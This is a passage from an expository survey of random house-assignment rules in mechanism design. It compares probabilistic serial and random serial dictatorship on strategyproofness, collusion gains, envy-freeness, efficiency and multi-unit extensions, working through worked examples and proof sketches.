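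Bade cites a theorem by Pápai that a rule without lotteries is group-strategyproof exactly when it is strategyproof and non-bossy. A rule is non-bossy if no agent can change another's house without changing its own. Random serial dictatorship has both properties but is not group-strategyproof, so the equivalence does not extend to rules with lotteries.

### How much colluders can gain

Huang and colleagues measure how much a group can gain in expected utility when its members know everyone's preferences. For each member, they divide its utility after the joint lie by its utility from truth-telling. They then define two worst-case measures for groups of at most c agents:

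- The **group incentive ratio** looks at the member who gains least. If it is 3, no group can more than triple the utility of every member.
- The **strong group incentive ratio** looks at the member who gains most, but counts only lies that leave no member worse off.

Under the all-houses version of PS, both ratios are exactly c + 1 for every group size c, so two colluders can at most triple their utilities. The upper bound holds for any numbers of agents and houses, but the worst case approaches it only as both numbers grow. For c = 1 the bound is 2, which is the limit of Li and colleagues' more precise bound for a single liar.

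The proof of the upper bound compares PS with round-robin, in which agents take turns picking one whole house. If the houses are split into (n!)^m equal pieces each and agents take turns picking pieces instead, each agent gets the same fraction of every house as under PS. With this many pieces, each stage of the eating procedure corresponds to a whole number of rounds.

Huang and colleagues then follow one colluder, whom they place first in the picking order. As with single liars, the worst case is an agent who values some houses at 1 and the rest at 0. If this agent gets U valuable pieces in a truthful run, all the valuable pieces are gone after U rounds, because the agent takes one in every round until none is left.

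The proof bounds the number of pieces from those rounds that the agent has taken, or could still take because the lies left them unpicked. Each of the agent's own turns adds at most two such pieces, one it takes and one it leaves for later. Each turn of another colluder adds at most one, and the honest agents' turns add none. After U rounds, the count is at most 2U + (c − 1)U = (c + 1)U, and it does not rise afterwards.

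This argument does not depend on the requirement that the other colluders be no worse off. So even if they sacrifice their own interests to help one member, that member's utility cannot exceed c + 1 times its truthful level.

To show that every member can come close to the bound at once, Huang and colleagues use colluders who want very different numbers of houses. One version of their construction has 3,000 houses and ten agents, two of them colluders. Agent 1 values 100 houses, and agent 2 values those and 900 others. If everyone is truthful, agent 1 gets 10 valuable houses and agent 2 gets 100.

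The honest agents want only some of these houses, so the colluders compete for those first and leave the safe ones for later. Agent 1 gets 8 of the contested houses it values and all 20 of the safe houses it values. Agent 2 gets 80 contested houses and the 180 safe ones that agent 1 does not want. Their utilities rise to 2.8 and 2.6 times their levels under truthful reporting. Agent 2 still gains despite giving up the 20 safe houses because it values so many others.

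This worst case needs far more houses than agents. Huang and colleagues give no separate bound for cases with no more houses than agents, where c + 1 may be far too pessimistic.

They also find that round-robin with whole objects has the same group incentive ratio of c + 1, but its strong ratio is unbounded once two agents collude. In their example, agent 1 leaves its favourite object for agent 2, who values it very highly and would not otherwise get it. Agent 1 takes two other objects that together are worth more to it than the bundle it would get by telling the truth. Under PS, a truthful agent always gets some of its favourite object, so a partner cannot multiply its utility without limit.

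## Choosing a rule when truthful reports matter

When each agent receives one house, PS is the only rule that satisfies ordinal efficiency, envy-freeness and a mild further condition. Full strategyproofness requires giving up some efficiency or fairness, and the usual choice is random serial dictatorship. When agents receive several houses, no rule has all the properties that PS has in the one-house case.

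### What singles out PS

Bogomolnaia and Heo (2012), in *Probabilistic assignment of objects*, prove that PS is the only rule that is ordinally efficient, envy-free and boundedly invariant. Bounded invariance means that if an agent changes its report only below its top k houses, every agent's share of each of those k houses stays the same.

Heo (2011), in an earlier paper of the same title, gives an example that shows what the condition excludes. The rule in the example follows PS except when four agents submit these rankings:

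- agent 1 ranks A, B, C, D
- agents 2 and 3 rank A, C, D, B
- agent 4 ranks C, B, A, D

| Agent | Shares of A, B, C, D under PS | Shares under Heo's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 11/18, 0, 1/18) | (1/3, 1/2, 0, 1/6) |
| 2 and 3 | (1/3, 0, 2/9, 4/9) | (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3) |
| 4 | (0, 7/18, 5/9, 1/18) | (0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6) |

Both assignments are ordinally efficient and envy-free. But if agent 4 reports C, A, B, D, Heo's rule goes back to PS and agent 4's share of C rises from 1/3 to 5/9. This violates bounded invariance, since C is at the top of both reports. Agent 4 also gains from this lie under any utilities, because its new lottery, (0, 7/18, 5/9, 1/18), dominates the truthful one.

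Changing what the rule does after the lie would not help. Suppose bounded invariance holds, so agents 2, 3 and 4 still have 1/3 of C each after agent 4 moves A up to second place. Agent 4 cannot have any of A, because agents 2 and 4 would both gain by trading some of agent 4's A for some of agent 2's C. Agent 4's total share of C and A is therefore 1/3. To keep agent 4 from envying them, agents 2 and 3 must each have at most 1/3 of C and A combined, so they cannot have any of A either. Agent 1 then has all of A, and agents 2 and 3, who also rank A first, envy agent 1.

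Heo's general proof repeats this step. It treats each lottery as a schedule in which the agent eats its shares at speed 1, from its best house down. PS is the only rule under which no agent ever leaves a house before it runs out. Suppose another rule has the three properties. So for some rankings, an agent i leaves a house X while some of it remains. Let τ be the earliest moment at which this happens, and let j be an agent who eats some of X after τ.

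1. Change i's report by taking the houses that j prefers to X but i ranks below X, and moving them up to just below X.
2. By bounded invariance, everyone's shares of X and of the houses i ranks above X stay the same.
3. Agent i gets none of the houses it moved up, because it would trade them for some of j's X. Its total share of X, the houses above X and the houses it moved up is still τ.
4. This group includes every house that j likes at least as much as X. Since i must not envy j, j's total share of those houses is at most τ.
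5. Agent j must now finish its share of X by time τ, although the share is as large as before and j used to finish it later. This is impossible if everyone still eats as under PS until τ, so somebody must leave an unfinished house before τ.

Repeating the change produces an earlier moment each time. There are only finitely many sets of rankings, and each has a single earliest moment, so the process must end.

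The theorem needs all three properties. Giving everyone an equal share of every house is envy-free and boundedly invariant, but not efficient. Letting agents choose in a fixed order is efficient and boundedly invariant, but not envy-free.

Only the part of bounded invariance that concerns an agent's own shares is a weaker form of strategyproofness, although *On Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (2025) describes the whole condition that way. Suppose agent 1 chooses first among four houses, and its ranking of its two worst houses decides whether agent 2 or agent 3 chooses next. Nobody can gain by lying, but agent 1 can determine who gets its second-best house by reordering its two worst, which violates bounded invariance.

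The same paper reports that Chun and Yun (2020) strengthened Bogomolnaia and Moulin's impossibility theorem by replacing strategyproofness with a weaker condition, which says that an agent cannot change its total share of its k best houses by reordering houses within that group or below it. An organiser who wants ordinal efficiency and equal treatment of equals must therefore accept that an agent can sometimes change its total share this way. PS allows this in the three-agent example, where agent 1 raises its total share of its two best houses from 3/4 to 5/6 by swapping them in its report.

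Two other characterizations of PS do not involve changes of report. Kesten, Kurino and Ünver showed that a single fairness condition is enough to characterize PS, and Heo gives a short proof. If agent i receives some of a house, i's total share of that house and the houses i prefers to it must be no larger than any other agent j's total share of that house and the houses j prefers to it. In terms of the meal, nobody may keep eating a house after another agent has left it for one that agent ranks lower.

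Bogomolnaia (2015), in *Random assignment*, describes PS in terms of each agent's total share of its best houses. Each agent has one total for its best house, one for its two best, one for its three best and so on. When all agents' totals are listed from smallest to largest, PS makes the smallest as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. It is the only rule that does so, even if agents are indifferent between some houses or supplies are not whole numbers.

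### The 2015 characterisation and its correction

Bogomolnaia's paper also shows that PS is the only rule that is ordinally efficient, envy-free and lexicographically strategyproof. An organiser who wants the first two properties and truthful reports from lexicographic agents must therefore use PS.

This theorem also follows from two results already described. Lexicographic strategyproofness implies upper invariance, and PS is the only ordinally efficient and envy-free rule that satisfies it.

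In a 2024 correction to Bogomolnaia's paper, Alcalde and Peris prove that the version of the Boston mechanism Bogomolnaia designed for random assignment is not lexicographically strategyproof. The Boston mechanism is a school-choice method that favours agents who rank an object higher. Because of this result, Alcalde and Peris write, it is an open question whether PS is the only efficient, envy-free and strategyproof rule for lexicographic agents.

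The correction does not seem to affect the theorem, which requires envy-freeness in the sense of stochastic dominance. The open question makes sense if envy-freeness is also judged lexicographically, so that an agent only has to prefer its own lottery to the others' in the lexicographic order. More rules might meet this weaker requirement. The Boston mechanism would have been an example, but the correction rules it out.

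With three agents and three houses, random serial dictatorship meets the weaker requirement, as PS does. It is strategyproof, it is ordinally efficient at that size, and Cho shows that lexicographic agents never envy each other under it. In the three-agent example, however, it gives agent 1 the lottery (5/6, 0, 1/6), while PS gives (3/4, 0, 1/4).

Random serial dictatorship is no longer ordinally efficient with four or more agents, so a second rule would have to be some other rule. For a model where houses can have different supplies, Saban and Sethuraman had already stated in 2014 that the three lexicographic properties do not characterise PS. This seems to conflict with calling the question open, unless their examples depend on particular sizes or supplies.

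### Scarce supplies and ties

If some house is available in a quantity below 1, truth-telling may not be a best response for lexicographic agents under PS. Saban and Sethuraman asked whether another rule would do better when supply equals demand. Schulman and Vazirani summarise the results. For any smallest supply below 1, the number of agents, the other supplies and the rankings can be chosen so that no rule is efficient, envy-free and strategyproof for lexicographic agents. If any rule has all three properties for given supplies, PS does too.

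The three properties can conflict. For example, two tenants each need a flat for 12 months, and three flats, A, B and C, are free for 8 months each. Tenant 1 ranks them A, B, C, and tenant 2 ranks them B, C, A.

Any efficient rule gives tenant 1 all 8 months of A. Tenant 1 also needs x months of B and 4 − x months of C, and tenant 2 gets the rest. Efficiency and envy-freeness allow any x from 0 to 4, but each tenant has a lie that restricts it:

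- **Tenant 1 can report B, A, C.** Both tenants then rank B first, so envy-freeness gives each of them 4 months of it. Efficiency gives all of A to tenant 1 and all of C to tenant 2. Tenant 1 ends with 8 months of A and 4 of B, which is better than telling the truth unless x is 4.
- **Tenant 2 can report B, A, C.** Both tenants then rank C last, so envy-freeness gives each of them 4 months of it. Efficiency gives all of A to tenant 1 and all of B to tenant 2. Tenant 2 ends with 8 months of B and 4 of C, which is better than telling the truth unless x is 0.

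Since x cannot be both 4 and 0, under every efficient and envy-free rule one of the tenants gains by lying. PS sets x to 0, so under PS tenant 1 gains. This argument uses envy-freeness in the sense of stochastic dominance. Lexicographic envy-freeness leads to the same contradiction if tenant 1 can also have the ranking A, C, B.

Saban and Sethuraman also prove that the three properties are incompatible if agents may be indifferent between houses, even when every supply is 1. When ties are allowed, an agent can also lie by inventing a preference between two houses it likes equally, or by hiding a real one. An organiser who relies on the guarantee for lexicographic agents must therefore ask for strict rankings, but the guarantee still does not cover agents who really are indifferent.

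### Random serial dictatorship

In an earlier example, random serial dictatorship left four agents with shares of h1 and h2 that they would all have liked to trade. The same happens with h3 and h4 if the agents also disagree about those, for example if agents 1 and 2 rank the houses h1, h2, h3, h4, and agents 3 and 4 rank them h2, h1, h4, h3.

| Agent 1's lottery | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
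| PS | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |

Under random serial dictatorship, agent 1 gets its second choice if agent 2 chooses first and agent 1 second, which happens with probability 1/12. PS avoids such mismatches, and its lottery dominates the random serial dictatorship lottery for all four agents.

In this example, the agents get no extra protection in return. If the others are truthful, agent 1 cannot gain by lying under PS, whatever its utilities. By the lemma for lexicographic agents, it cannot get more than half of h1. All four agents start with h1 and h2, so the two houses are gone by time 1/2, and agent 1's combined share of them cannot exceed 1/2. Its total share of its three best houses is already 1. But the organiser has to choose the rule before seeing the rankings, and with other rankings PS gives some agents a reason to lie.

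Losses of this kind are common in large problems. Cho cites Manea's theorem that the fraction of ranking profiles for which random serial dictatorship gives an ordinally efficient assignment goes to zero as the numbers of agents and houses grow. The theorem shows how often the assignment could be improved, but not by how much. Che and Kojima (2010) proved that the two rules' assignments converge as the number of copies of each type of house grows, so a university with hundreds of identical rooms would lose very little with either rule.

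Random serial dictatorship is also less fair than PS. In the example with three agents and three houses, it gives agent 1 the lottery (5/6, 0, 1/6) and agent 2 the lottery (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). Agent 2 ranks h2 first and h1 second. If agent 2 values h2, h1 and h3 at 7, 6 and 0, its own lottery is worth 4.5 and agent 1's is worth 5, so it envies agent 1. With lexicographic preferences, agent 2 would not envy agent 1, because agent 1 has no chance of getting h2.

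Lexicographic agents never envy each other under random serial dictatorship because any two agents have the same chances of each place in the order. If agent j receives agent i's favourite house under one order, i receives it when the two trade places, so i's share of that house is at least as large as j's. The shares are equal only if both agents have the same favourite. In that case, the same comparison applies to i's second choice, and so on down the ranking.

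Nesterov proved that no other strategyproof rule can remove the remaining envy without giving up ex post efficiency. In *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) show exactly when random serial dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies strategyproofness, ex post efficiency and equal treatment of equals. With at least two agents and two houses, it is the only such rule if there are at most three agents, or exactly four agents and four houses, while at every other size other rules also have all three properties.

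Their alternatives start from a rule that gives the same assignment as random serial dictatorship when averaged over all ways of naming the agents. They adjust this rule for a few sets of rankings, preserving strategyproofness and efficiency, and then average again. Some of the resulting rules also satisfy bounded invariance. In large enough markets, some satisfy both bounded invariance and the requirement that no agent can change another's lottery without changing its own.

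Stronger requirements do single out random serial dictatorship. Basteck's *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025) uses responsiveness to preferences, meaning that an assignment becomes more likely when agents come to rank it higher. Ben Zaquen and Holzman also cite a result by Pycia and Troyan that replaces strategyproofness with obvious strategyproofness. When agents take turns choosing from the remaining houses, even someone who cannot reason about what others might do can see that taking the best one is optimal. This is harder to see under PS, because participants have to think through the whole eating process to check that they should be truthful.

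Neither rule takes account of how strong agents' preferences are. Suppose three agents all rank house A first, B second and C third, so that both rules give each of them 1/3 of every house. Agent 1 values the houses at 10, 8 and 0, and agent 2 at 10, 1 and 0. If agent 1 gave agent 2 1/6 of A and 1/6 of C in return for 1/3 of B, agent 1's expected utility would rise from 6 to 7 and agent 2's from about 3.7 to 5. A rule based only on rankings cannot produce this trade and still treat agents with the same ranking equally. Asking agents for their utilities does not solve the problem either, because Zhou proved in 1990 that no rule that does so can be efficient in expected utility, strategyproof and fair to agents with the same utilities.

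There is a limit to what truthful agents lose under PS in this way. Suppose there are n agents and n houses, and no house has negative utility. If a house runs out at time t, each agent has until then eaten only houses it likes at least as much, so its expected utility is at least t times the value of that house. Now measure each agent's utility under some other assignment as a multiple of its utility under PS. The house that runs out at time t can add at most 1/t to the sum of these multiples. The k-th house to run out lasts until at least k/n, so the average multiple is at most

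1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

With ten agents, the bound is about 2.93, so no assignment can triple everyone's expected utility. The bound grows only logarithmically with n, and Garg and colleagues (2025) also found this loss to be logarithmic.

The choice between the probabilistic serial rule (PS) and random serial dictatorship depends mainly on what the agents know and how they value the houses. If a few colleagues who know each other's tastes are dividing unique offices that they value almost equally, they may gain by lying under PS but not under random serial dictatorship. If applicants know little about each other or care much more about their first choices, truth-telling is usually optimal under PS as well, and PS gives them a more efficient and fairer assignment than random serial dictatorship.

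### Several houses per agent

The conflict between the two tenants also arises when two agents divide three whole houses. The same argument applies if we replace 8 months with one house and 12 months with one and a half houses. The lies also give lotteries that dominate those from truthful reports, so no ordinally efficient and envy-free rule is even weakly strategyproof in this case. This is an instance of Kojima's impossibility theorem for agents who receive more than one object.

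A weaker fairness requirement does not solve the problem. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) lists a related impossibility by Aziz and Kasajima for agents who receive several objects. With two agents, the impossibility holds even if fairness requires only that the names of agents and objects do not matter. For example, when agent 1 reports B, A, C and agent 2 reports B, C, A, swapping the agents and swapping A and C leaves the reports unchanged. The rule must therefore split B equally, as envy-freeness also required.

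An organiser with more houses than agents must therefore give something up. The table compares the options for the earlier example with two agents and four houses, where agent 1 ranks h1, h2, h3, h4 and agent 2 ranks h2, h3, h1, h4.

| Rule | Agent 1's shares of h1 to h4 if both are truthful |
|---|---|
| PS, one-house version | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| PS, all-houses version | (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| Multi-unit-eating PS | (3/4, 1/2, 1/4, 1/2) |
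| Random serial dictatorship with a quota of two | (1, 1/2, 0, 1/2) |

The one-house version keeps all the guarantees of PS, including lexicographic strategyproofness, but leaves m − n houses unassigned. A second round for the remaining houses would bring back the incentive to lie. For example, suppose agent 2 instead ranks the houses h2, h3, h4, h1. Agent 1 could then put h2 first in the first round and, if it won h2, still get h1 in the second. This would give it half of h2 in addition to all of h1.

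**Multi-unit-eating PS** applies when each agent must receive the same whole number of houses, c. Each agent eats its c best remaining houses at the same time. In the example, agent 1 starts on h1 and h2 together, so it no longer has to choose which to eat first, and the lie that works in the all-houses version has no effect. Aziz proved that this rule is envy-free and weakly strategyproof.

The rule is not ordinally efficient, because agent 1 ends with 1/4 of h3 and agent 2 with 1/4 of h1, and both would prefer to swap these shares. It is also not lexicographically strategyproof. If agent 1 reports h1, h4, h2, h3, it eats h1 and h4 while agent 2 eats h2 and h3, and all four houses run out at time 1. Agent 1's share of its favourite house rises from 3/4 to 1, because h2 now lasts until time 1 and agent 2 never moves on to h1. The rule is therefore of little use to an organiser who expects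 agents to have lexicographic preferences.

**Random serial dictatorship with quotas** puts the agents in a random order and lets each take a fixed number of its best remaining houses in a single turn. The number depends on the agent's place in the order. The rule is strategyproof for the same reason as the version with one house per agent. Hosseini and Larson, in *Multiple Assignment Problems under Lexicographic Preferences*, show that it is also envy-free and ex post efficient for lexicographic agents. In the example, agent 1 can tell the truth and get the same lottery that it could get only by lying under the all-houses version.

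Hosseini and Larson also show that, when agents have lexicographic preferences, serial dictatorships with quotas are the only rules without lotteries that are Pareto efficient, strategyproof, non-bossy and independent of the names of the objects. *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Lexicographic Preferences* (2020) restates this result.

Expected-utility agents can lose more from this rule than lexicographic agents. An agent who chose h1 and h2 might want to trade h2 for h3 and h4, and the other agent might agree. A lexicographic agent would refuse, since it never gives up a better house for worse ones. The rule's envy-freeness also holds only before the draw. If both agents have the same ranking and a quota of two, one gets the two best houses and the other gets the two worst.

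The all-houses version of PS gives two agents with the same ranking each a half share of every house, but allows a more balanced draw. The organiser can treat each unit of eating time as one house to be received, so that each agent gets either h1 or h2 from the first unit and either h3 or h4 from the second. Letting the agents take turns picking one house at a time would also even out the bundles, but they could then postpone safe houses again.

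Quotas can reduce the inequality for lexicographic agents. *Fair and Efficient Allocations* also requires that any envy disappear when any single object is removed from the envied bundle. If an agent who chose early took two houses, a later agent with the same ranking would still envy that agent after the worse house was removed. Everyone except the last agent must therefore take exactly one house, and the last agent gets the rest. With two heirs and four heirlooms, the winner of the coin toss would take one heirloom and the loser would receive the other three. This is fair if both heirs care above all about their favourite, but an heir who values all four almost equally would prefer to lose the toss and receive three.
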